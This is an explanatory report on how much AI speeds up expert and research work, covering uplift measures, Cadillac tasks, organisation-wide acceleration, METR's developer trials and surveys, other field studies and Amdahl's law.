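# How much AI speeds up expert research work, and what happens to expertise when routine tasks are automated

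## What does it mean to say that AI speeds up an expert's work?

AI systems now do much of the routine work in research and other skilled occupations, such as writing code, running experiments, searching the literature and checking images. Economists and AI researchers measure the effect as *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises the productivity of a person or a group. An uplift of 1x means no change, and 2x means that the same people get twice as much done. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) points out that workers report feeling two to ten times as productive with AI, yet national output and productivity were growing only modestly in May 2026. Part of that gap reflects uncertainty about what AI can do, but much of it arises because people use "uplift" for several different quantities.

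How much faster does an expert finish a whole job when AI does parts of it, and what does the expert stop learning as a result?

### A researcher's week

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the work of a researcher at a company that trains language models into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. It lists more than sixty tasks under these phases and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it alone), based on the authors' own judgment.

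People still make nearly all the choices between ideas for improving a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch's phases to classify how the company's researchers used coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. Use grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

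Once a researcher has chosen a problem, they need to design experiments, which AI has recently become very good at. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight research problems. Participants could only propose experiments and interpret the results, and the same coding agent implemented everyone's experiments. Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 used *compute* (the computing capacity available for running experiments and training models) 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem. The size of this advantage is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and the participants did not choose the problems themselves.

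AI has most visibly changed the middle of the week, when researchers build and run experiments. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as of May 2026 the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. At OpenAI, agents have become so useful for troubleshooting that one team stopped holding the office hours where researchers used to bring broken experiments.

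AI is less reliable at analysis and writing than at engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to processors. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' manuscripts. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both manuscripts outright. One agent tested a handful of signals from inside a model and, when none worked, concluded that no working signal existed. Both manuscripts were also hard to read and over the page limit.

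Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written the manuscripts, and the main model in the study was older than Opus 5.5. Still, the failure is consistent with the success in *TasteVal*, where the researcher's question had already been turned into a score and every attempt got quick feedback. Kirgis and colleagues instead left the agents to judge what would count as an answer. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a broad survey of the field through June 2026, found roughly the same divide, with AI reliable on structured work done with tools and fragile on novel ideas and scientific judgment. Newer models are reliable on more kinds of work, but still not all. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including the strongest public ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

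The work AI does in an expert's week is mostly *routine tasks*, meaning well-specified parts of a job whose results somebody can check, such as coding a defined experiment. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a machine-learning paper, discloses extensive use of AI agents. They proposed and criticised designs, wrote the scripts, launched and watched the runs, and drafted the analyses. The human authors reviewed each design and result, and they registered every experiment in advance to keep unchecked output out of the findings.

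### Three measures of uplift

If AI halves the time that coding takes, a researcher will probably code more, or attempt things that used to take too long, rather than work fewer hours. AI therefore changes which tasks fill the week, and the measured speedup depends greatly on whether one times the tasks from a week with AI or a week without it. For this reason, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, distinguished three measures in a May 2026 note.

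*Uplift on old tasks* is the time a person's work took before AI, divided by the time the same work would take with AI. *Uplift on new tasks* applies to the work the person chooses once AI is available, including any tasks done without it. It is the time that work would take without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI available. *Uplift in value* is the increase in the value of what the person produces when they are free to change how they spend their time. If value has a natural unit, such as revenue or papers finished, this uplift is a simple ratio. If it doesn't, Cunningham and Whitfill instead ask how much longer the person would need without AI to do equally well.

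In METR's example, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day producing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and so now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

The old day's work took eight hours. With AI it would take six hours, four for the documents and two for the pull requests. Uplift on old tasks is 8/6, a gain of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, a gain of 50%.

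Uplift in value lies between the two, and the reason takes only a little arithmetic. Assume that doubling everything the engineer produces doubles its worth. With AI, the engineer could keep the old mix of work and fit a third more of it into eight hours. Someone who chooses well will do at least as well as that, so the gain in value is at least 33%. For the upper bound, run the argument backwards. The new day's output would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the engineer could always have produced two-thirds of it in eight. The engineer preferred four documents and four pull requests. Those must have been worth at least two-thirds of the new output, which means the new output is worth at most one and a half times the old. In general:

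uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The economist Alexander Konüs proved this result in 1924 for the cost of living, which poses the same problem. When prices change, people change what they buy, so the measured change in the cost of living depends on whether you use last year's shopping basket or this year's.

The *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, determines where the value falls between the bounds. If every pull request needed its own document, the elasticity would be zero, the engineer would keep the old mix, and all three measures would equal 33%. METR assumes that substitution is easier than this, with value equal to the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. Value then rises from 4 to about 5.66, or 41%.

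The choice of measure hardly matters when the gain is this small, but it matters when the gain is large. Suppose a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, while a document still takes an hour. Under the same formula for value, the engineer used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day and now finishes four of each. The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, and the new day's work would previously have taken 24 hours.

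| Pull requests become | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| 5 times as fast | 67% | 124% | 200% |

The second engineer is 67%, 124% or 200% more productive, depending on the measure, and all three figures are correct. The spread between them grows as AI gets better at particular tasks, so the choice of measure matters more in 2026 than it did when AI only completed lines of code.

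Estimates often combine data on the tasks people did before AI with data on the tasks they now do with it, without saying so. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They took the share of work on which people regularly use Claude (11%, weighted by wages) from a catalogue of pre-AI tasks. They took the time saving (80%) from requests people had made to Claude, and people tend to bring it the requests it handles well. A translator may save 80% of the time on one paragraph and far less on the rest of the job. After re-examining the estimate, METR therefore suspects it is too high, even though a calculation based on pre-AI tasks should produce an underestimate.

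Experiments have a similar problem. In a *randomized trial*, researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get AI. This removes many sources of error, but it doesn't determine which tasks go into the trial. Participants who have hardly used AI will bring roughly their old tasks, but after a year of using it they will bring different ones. This makes a series of such trials over time hard to interpret, as Cunningham (2026) notes in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*.

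### Cadillac tasks

The gap between time saved and value gained is widest for tasks that people take on only because AI has made them faster. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", a name that comes from Cunningham's comparison of AI's effect to selling a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota, rather than cutting the price of every car. A buyer who would have been content with the Toyota now drives a much more expensive car and is somewhat better off, but by less than the difference between the two cars' original prices.

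To take an example from Cunningham's own habits, suppose that Cunningham spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT review literature, and that the same reviews would take eight hours by hand. The speedup on the task is roughly 100x, which seems to fit sixteen hours of work into an eight-hour day. But Cunningham would not otherwise have spent eight hours a day reading. Similarly, Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one from a single request. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, and the gain felt enormous. But that author had written almost no such software before, which suggests that the apps had never been worth much effort. For tasks like these, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor.

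Some tasks that nobody would have done without AI may still be valuable. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge guessed that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were presumably worth less than four years of a person's time, since nobody had been willing to spend that long on them, but more than the time someone was willing to spend supervising Claude. Their value could lie anywhere in that very wide range, and counting the hours saved does not narrow it.

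The ordering of the three measures also assumes that people know how much AI helps them on each task and divide their time accordingly, which is often not the case. Suppose the engineer in the first example wrongly believes that AI has sped up documents, and shifts to six documents and four pull requests a day. That work would take ten hours without AI and takes eight with it. Uplift on new tasks is now 25%, below the 33% on old tasks, and value (by METR's formula) rises by only 22%. Learning can have a similar effect. Someone who spends a month giving an agent jobs it does badly, to find its limits, may be using the time sensibly and still look slow. METR adds that employers find it hard to reward people for productivity itself, and that there is no natural boundary between one task and the next.

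### Speeding up an organisation

Companies that build AI want a figure for the whole organisation. Anthropic reported an uplift of about 4x among its staff from its model Mythos Preview. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, pointed out that this figure could mean at least four things, which Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out.

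*Serial labor acceleration* is the factor by which everyone at a company would have to speed up everything they do, including meetings and thinking, without AI, for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. It is also called *researcher uplift*, meaning how much faster a researcher would have to work without AI to produce as much as with it. For a single person, it is close to METR's uplift in value, since both measure how much unaided work would be as good as the work done with AI.

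*Parallel labor acceleration* measures the benefit of AI in extra staff instead of extra speed. It is the factor by which a company would have to multiply its staff to be as well off without AI, if the new people were as skilled and well informed as the present ones. Having ten times as many people is worth much less than having the same people work ten times as fast, because some steps have to wait for others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, the factory's productivity will not double within ten minutes, because someone must find an improvement, install it and test it before the next one can build on it. Many AI agents working in parallel may be more like extra staff than extra speed.

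*Current work acceleration* is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. It is uplift on new tasks, measured for a whole company, and Cadillac tasks inflate it in the same way. The last of the four measures, the *fraction of work done by AIs*, is the hardest to convert into any of the others, although it is the easiest to count, for instance in lines of code.

Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence and precision, that serial labor acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55x in April 2026. A company could have a current work acceleration of 4x and a serial labor acceleration of 1.55x at the same time. An organisation's *bottleneck*, the part of a process that has not sped up, also limits its overall pace.

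The fraction of work done by AI is not very informative by itself. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then, when pressed, limited the claim to many of its teams. Greenblatt investigated this in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, relying partly on private conversations with employees. A minority of teams had reached about 90% of merged code, but the figure across the company was more like 50%. Including scripts that were run once and thrown away brought it back up towards 90%.

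Greenblatt guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. Imagine an engineer who writes 100 lines a day by hand. With an agent, the engineer still writes those 100 lines, and the agent adds 900 more for charts, one-off checks and a web page for browsing results. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the engineer's original work goes no faster, and the only gain is whatever the extra code is worth. Code can be well made and still not matter much. This answers a reader who objected that merged code has to pass review, so a gain this small would imply a collapse in quality. Typing was also only part of the engineer's day, and an engineer whose agent does the typing still has to specify the work and check it.

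By May 2026, more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic was written by AI, and engineers were merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### What the measures leave out

All these quantities measure output. A person who codes an experiment and watches it fail also gets a *learning signal*, which is information from doing a task and seeing how it turns out that improves later judgment. Uplift on old tasks counts an avoided hour of debugging purely as a gain. But if that hour would have taught the researcher which kinds of experiment tend to break, part of the gain is offset later by poorer judgment.

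Researchers may depend on that information for their *research taste*, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and of judging what results mean. Careers at Anthropic traditionally progressed toward choosing problems. New employees fixed things like an export button that someone else had reported broken, more experienced ones worked out why a network slowed down under load, and the most senior decided what the team should build next. AI now does the first kind of job and much of the second.

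AI could weaken expertise in two ways, which call for different evidence. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill that a person already had, as when a veteran programmer can no longer find a fault without help. A newcomer may instead never learn to find faults, a problem that a test of veterans before and after they adopt AI would miss. One employee whom Anthropic quotes described days when everything breaks and said, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore," but that is a single remark and may describe only a bad day. Neither problem would necessarily show up in this year's uplift, because a researcher with fading judgment and a good AI agent can produce more code and more experiments for some time before anyone notices that they are the wrong ones.

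## How much faster do experts work with AI in trials and surveys?

The best-known trial of AI in expert work found that it slowed people down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who help maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The AI tools date from February to June 2025 and are far behind those of late 2026, so the slowdown is a historical result. The trial still matters because the programmers, when asked, said AI had sped them up.

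### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for, and earned $150 an hour.

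Fixing the tasks before the coin flip closes a loophole. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or pull requests, and AI can raise both without getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code. Becker and colleagues measured the time to finish a task that the developer had already described:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The raw average time was 34% longer with AI, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this. Their speed with AI was therefore about 0.84x their speed without it (1/1.19).

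Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After they finished, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts who had read a detailed description of the trial were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they knew fairly well which tasks would take long. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

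The developers also recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. They spent that time instead writing prompts, waiting for the model, checking its output and, to a lesser extent, doing nothing visible.

Becker and colleagues tested twenty possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were free to stop using AI if they noticed that it slowed them down, but over-optimism probably kept them using it. They also knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they had most experience with. The projects were big and complex, and developers reported that AI performed badly in them, sometimes editing unrelated parts of a file. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted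 fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Finally, much of what maintainers know was not written down. One developer mentioned a line that had to stay for compatibility with older versions in an unusual case, but the model had no access to that information.

The evidence for nine possible explanations for the slowdown was mixed or missing. Some developers thought the experiment had pushed them to overuse AI, but those who reported normal use slowed down by a similar amount. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work with AI, which suggests they may have done more than the task required. But that difference could be chance, and the developers who admitted to expanding their tasks slowed down less than the others. Waiting for the model took only 4% of the time. Developers who had used Cursor before were no faster,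 and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours, so inexperience with the tool does not clearly explain the slowdown. The researchers could not determine whether better prompting would have helped, or whether the order of tasks, the developers' choice of short tasks or the quality of their first drafts had distorted the result.

The ninth explanation, for which the evidence is unclear, is that people accept slower work if it is easier. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and an hour of steering a tool may well seem shorter than an hour of writing code. This would explain why people kept using AI even though it slowed them down, and perhaps why they misjudged its effect on their speed, but the trial did not measure effort well enough to tell.

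The remaining six explanations found little support. Developers mostly worked in editors like their usual ones, rarely used AI when they weren't allowed to, and mostly used what were then leading models. Dropping unfinished tasks, measuring time differently or changing the statistical method made little difference. All these checks split a small trial into smaller pieces, so the researchers call them suggestive. They also warn against extending the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where their own findings suggest AI would help more.

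### Why the follow-up probably understates the gain

METR, which also ran the first trial, began a second one in August 2025 (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. For each task, a coin flip again decided whether the developer could use AI.

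Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), a speedup of about 1.22x. New developers took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more), a speedup of about 1.04x. Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the trial very weak evidence for the size of the gain, because AI use had become normal and people no longer wanted to work without it.

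A growing share of the developers METR approached were unwilling to take part because the trial required them to do about half their tasks without AI. The developers most reluctant to give up AI are presumably those who expect to gain most from it, so a trial without them would underestimate the average gain across all developers.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they held some tasks back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours alone but two with AI. Holding back such tasks can make a trial underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that each take twenty hours by hand and two hours with AI. The whole list takes 80 hours by hand and 44 with AI, a saving of 45%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks,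 the trial will show no saving.

The fee had also fallen, from $150 an hour to $50. Developers were paid less to put up with the tedium of working without AI, which probably drove away more of the developers and tasks that AI helps most. This also pushes the estimate down, and it makes the second trial harder to compare with the first.

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the tasks they did finish would make manual work look faster than it is, which would again hide part of the gain from AI.

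Coding agents also make it hard to say how long a task took. A developer may start an agent, work on something unrelated for forty minutes, and come back. Logging the full forty minutes makes AI look slow, but logging only the prompting may miss time spent thinking about the result. Timing one task after another also captures little of the benefit of running several at once, so on balance this problem too probably causes studies to understate the gain.

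Two smaller problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers had begun to pick tasks that suit agents, and the time saved on those tasks may exceed the value gained, as with the Cadillac tasks described earlier. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote. The time saving understates the benefit if the AI version had more tests and overstates it if the code was worse.

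METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound for these developers, though it is harder to say how far they fall below the true values. It notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias, but they may include the heavy users people most want to know about.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the public data, found a 6% speedup overall. The speedup was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most had a speedup of about 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best cases in the data, which gave a speedup of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI, but the true speedup could still be higher.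 If developers kept out tasks that AI would cut from twenty hours to two, a 90% saving, reweighting the tasks they submitted would not capture those savings.

### What technical workers report

Researchers can still ask people who won't work without AI how they would manage without it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI. They reported a smaller gain in the value of their work, with a median between 1.4x and 2x depending on how the question was worded.

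Respondents answered three questions about value: how long they would need, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's; how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value would remain without AI. METR expected the fraction question to give roughly the same uplift as the time question, but it didn't. METR also expected the copies question to give larger numbers, since extra people are worth less than extra speed, but it did not clearly do so. Respondents apparently sense that AI makes their work a good deal more valuable, but have no figure in mind that stays consistent when the question is worded differently.

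Cadillac tasks, which AI does quickly but which matter little to a project, would explain why the figures for value are lower than the figure for speed. METR gives the example of an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data.

METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They know better than most people that developers in the first trial misjudged their speed, so they may have corrected for this and answered more accurately. They may also have overcorrected, or their work may offer fewer chances to use AI well. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean the other groups' estimates are too high.

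It also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two of the questions about value. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two more described work that seemed beyond what agents could do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though this looked more like a gain in speed or quantity than in value. The other two gave too little information to judge. This was an informal check by people who already suspected exaggeration, and it covered only the extreme answers, so it doesn't show that a typical answer of 2x is wrong.

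There are other reasons for caution. Only about 2% of people emailed replied, while METR's staff and their contacts answered far more often. About 70% of participants were paid, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to spend time on a long questionnaire about AI. Respondents also said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but it is unclear what this figure measures, so it isn't strong evidence of a large gain. The answers varied widely, with some people offering more than their whole salary, and an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer.

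The same respondents estimated their uplift in value a year earlier, in March 2025, at 1.3x. The first trial was under way then, and its developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, a 1.25x speedup, but their measured speed with AI was 0.84x their speed without it. The survey's figure for 2025 is much closer to what the trial's developers believed than to what the trial measured, though the two studies asked different people different questions.

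In the trial, people's perceived speed was about 1.5 times their measured speed. Dividing the survey's 3x for 2026 by that factor gives 2x. This is only a rough guess, because the factor comes from 16 people using much older tools, and METR knows of no other study that collected both measurements from the same people. There is also no reason to think the error has stayed the same. Still, the calculation suggests that the true speedup could be well below the reported 3x and still be large. Quick polls deserve even less trust. When Anthropic's staff put their speedup at up to 12x in October 2026, METR called the answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

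### Estimates from work logs

Coding agents keep a record of everything they do, so researchers can estimate time savings without relying on people's memory. METR collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced with the agent Claude Code in January 2026. To measure the time they spent working with AI, METR counted the ten-minute windows in which each person typed at least one message, counting a window only once if the person was working with several agents. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI.

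The ratio ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real productivity gain.

The model's estimates of manual time are probably too long. On 34 transcripts that staff had also estimated, the model was typically within a factor of two or three of their figures, and its errors were mostly too high. It tends to count a task as a success when the user just stops responding, and its estimates are based on a generic engineer, though the real one is usually a specialist. The ten-minute windows may also miss time when someone reads an agent's output for a while without typing.

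Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI, also inflate the speedup ratio. In one sample of eight pull requests, three and a half were Cadillac tasks, and they made up about 47% of the estimated manual time.

The transcripts also omit the rest of the workday. Suppose a researcher codes with Claude Code for four hours at 4x and spends another four hours in meetings. The day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the overall uplift is 20/8, or 2.5x. The coding figure is only a soft upper limit on overall uplift, because the researcher could gain even more by using a chatbot for other work. METR doubts that this happened among its staff.

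The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This supports the concern that trials of one task at a time miss part of the benefit. But a sample of seven people is too small to show that running agents in parallel causes the gain, and the extra tasks people start while waiting may be less important.

### Researchers, designers and clinical staff

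Researchers often need to check whether another researcher's code produces the results in a paper. The work is tedious and fairly well specified, so AI ought to be good at it. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* with five evaluators and 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences. Each evaluator attempted ten papers, with five randomly assigned to be checked by hand and five with an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as agent sessions. The true ratio may be higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit a three-hour limit and none of the agent sessions did. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent did all the work after a person started it.

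The sample of five was small, and the evaluators were also authors of the paper. More importantly, the study timed the reproductions but did not establish whether they were correct. An earlier and much larger trial suggests why this matters. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers in 103 teams to reproduce social-science results without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or with ChatGPT in the lead. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, teams with an assistant 91%, and teams led by ChatGPT 37%. Teams without AI also found significantly more major coding errors than teams with an assistant.

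These teams worked in 2024, so the trial doesn't show what current agents can do, but it is useful for deciding what to measure. Nadgir and colleagues asked people only to reproduce a single result per paper, whereas Brodeur and colleagues also asked them to look for mistakes. People could reproduce results twice as fast with AI and still notice fewer mistakes, and only another trial that measures both could show whether this happens.

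In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators extracted information from trial plans into spreadsheets. Each did one plan by hand and another with a spreadsheet that AI had already filled in. With AI, the median time fell 40%, from 150 minutes to 90, and the average fell 28%, from about 168 minutes to about 121.

There is less evidence on lawyers, since the trials have mostly used students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, upper-level law students did six legal tasks with a legal research tool, with OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI, and both tools improved the quality and efficiency of their work. University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomized study of about 100 students in which AI also improved efficiency and performance on certain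 tasks. Neither study shows how much an experienced lawyer would gain.

A trial at the design-software company Figma shows the difference between novices and experts. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, gave 50 product designers and 50 product managers the same three changes to make to a social media app. Half of each group could use Figma Make, which produces designs from written instructions, and the others edited by hand. People with the tool took about 20% less time when each task is weighted equally. Total time fell by 27%, because the third and longest task sped up the most.

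Most of the gain went to the managers, who design less often. Their total time fell by 35%, or nearly 23 minutes. Designers' time fell by 17%, a reduction that was barely statistically significant. In another version of the analysis, that reduction shrank to about three minutes and was no longer significant. Designers were clearly faster only on the third task, building an animated comment panel. Similarly, in the first trial of programmers, AI was least helpful where people knew the most.

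The researchers timed only the tasks that people completed. Many managers failed the third task without the tool, which raised their completion rate by 38 percentage points. The managers who finished without it were therefore probably the better ones, so comparing their times with those of a broader group of AI users understates how much the tool helped managers. This matters less for designers, whose completion rates hardly changed. All four researchers work at Figma, although an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. The tasks came with a picture of the finished design, so participants did not have to decide what to make.

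In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), 13 climate scientists wrote a report on whether a major system of Atlantic currents is stable. They worked with an assistant based on Google's Gemini models, which wrote the first drafts, searched for papers and revised text on request. The scientists reviewed 79 papers and went through 104 versions of the report in a total of 46.5 logged hours. They estimated that such a report would normally take 100 to 200 hours or more, which implies that they worked roughly 2 to 4 times faster with AI.

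The study had no group that worked without AI, so its speedup figures depend on those estimates, which are not very consistent. Just over half of the scientists put their speedup at 2–3x, and 31% put it above 10x. A tenfold speedup would mean 465 hours by hand, more than twice the upper end of the usual range. The log also misses proofreading done outside the tool and may include some idle time. The scientists and the Google DeepMind staff who worked with them on the study were among the paper's authors.

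How the scientists used the drafts is better documented than how much time they saved. They kept the content of 94% of the AI's sentences, but 58% of the sentences in the final report had no counterpart in the AI's draft. They also corrected important claims, rejecting the draft's claim of a full scientific consensus that the currents had weakened and lowering the confidence level from medium to low for the claim that humans had caused the weakening. Accepting the draft unchanged would have saved more time but produced a worse report.

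### What each method can measure

The table converts these results to uplift in speed so they can be compared. For example, a 20% reduction in time becomes 1.25x.

| Study | Where the time without AI comes from | Uplift in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, developers | Measured | 0.84x |
| METR follow-up, new developers | Measured | 1.04x |
| METR follow-up, returning developers | Measured | 1.22x |
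| Stewart and colleagues, designers and managers | Measured | 1.25x |
| *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, coordinators | Measured | 1.67x (median) |
| Nadgir and colleagues, reproducing papers | Measured | 2.11x |
| Buck and colleagues, climate scientists | Participants' estimates | about 2–4x |
| METR survey, technical workers | Respondents' estimates | 3x (median) |
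| METR transcripts, assisted tasks only | A model's estimates | 1.5–13x |

No study that timed people working without AI found a speedup much above 2x. The higher figures all rely on someone's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. People surely estimate too high, which explains part of the gap. But timed studies also can't easily measure large speedups, because few people will spend twenty hours on a task that an agent does in two, and researchers who cap sessions at three hours can't observe such a task anyway. The two groups of studies also differ in date and kind of work, so the gap between them doesn't reliably measure how much people overestimate.

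Of these methods, only a randomized trial shows what AI caused. Its weakness is the choice of tasks. If participants bring their own, they hold back the ones they least want to do without AI. If the researchers set the tasks, as in the Figma trial, participants can't do this, but the result doesn't show which tasks people would choose or what the finished work is worth. METR has considered assigning each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, which would stop participants from choosing tasks based on the random assignment. It would also make more people refuse to take part and require a larger sample to detect the same effect. Shorter, better-paid experiments might keep more people in, but the pay needed would rise as working without AI becomes more painful.

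Transcripts cover messy real work, including work with several agents running at once, and they are easy to collect because the agents produce them anyway. They cannot show how AI performs on tasks people never give it. Surveys can cover the whole job and include direct questions about value, even at companies that would never allow a trial, but respondents have to imagine a month without AI. METR suggests also surveying managers, who may judge an employee's output more soberly than the employee does. It also proposes asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them.

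## Why does a large gain on some tasks give a smaller gain overall?

Most of the trials timed single tasks, and one task is rarely a large part of anyone's job. Nadgir and colleagues found that people reproduced results from papers 2.11 times as fast with an agent. A researcher who spends four hours of a forty-hour week reproducing results would save about two hours and finish the week's work only 6% faster. The overall gain depends on how much of the job AI speeds up and on what the person does with the time saved.

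### Amdahl's law

Call the time a week's work used to take 1, and suppose that AI makes a share b of that work g times as fast. That part now takes b/g, and the rest still takes 1 − b. The old time divided by the new time is therefore:

speedup = 1 / (b/g + 1 − b)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs that can run only partly in parallel.

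Suppose a researcher codes for 20 hours of a 40-hour week and AI makes coding ten times as fast. The coding now takes 2 hours and the whole week's work takes 22, so the overall speedup is 40/22, or 1.82x. Even if coding took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so faster coding alone can't give this researcher more than a 2x speedup. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − b), where b is the share of the original work time spent on the tasks that AI speeds up.

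Near the ceiling, faster AI coding adds little to the researcher's overall speedup. Going from ten times as fast to a hundred times raises it from 1.82x to 1.98x. Keeping coding at ten times and making the other 20 hours of work 1.5 times as fast would raise it to 2.61x. The overall speedup also depends heavily on b, the share of the week spent on work that AI speeds up. If coding and other work that AI speeds up tenfold filled 90% of the week instead of 50%, the overall speedup would be 5.3x and the ceiling 10x.

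Amdahl's law gives the speedup on the old week's work, which METR calls uplift on old tasks. But a researcher who saves 18 hours will probably use them to do more work. If each hour's worth of coding at the old speed still requires an hour of other work, the researcher can only do 1.82 times as much of both. If the mix can change, it may be better to do more of the tasks that have become faster.

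### When the mix of tasks can change

The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how much people shift toward work that becomes faster. If coding takes 1% less time relative to other work, someone who divides their time well will do s% more of it relative to other work. If coding becomes g times faster, the ratio of code to other output grows by a factor of g^s. Each piece of code takes 1/g of the time it used to, so the ratio of coding hours to other hours changes by a factor of g^(s−1).

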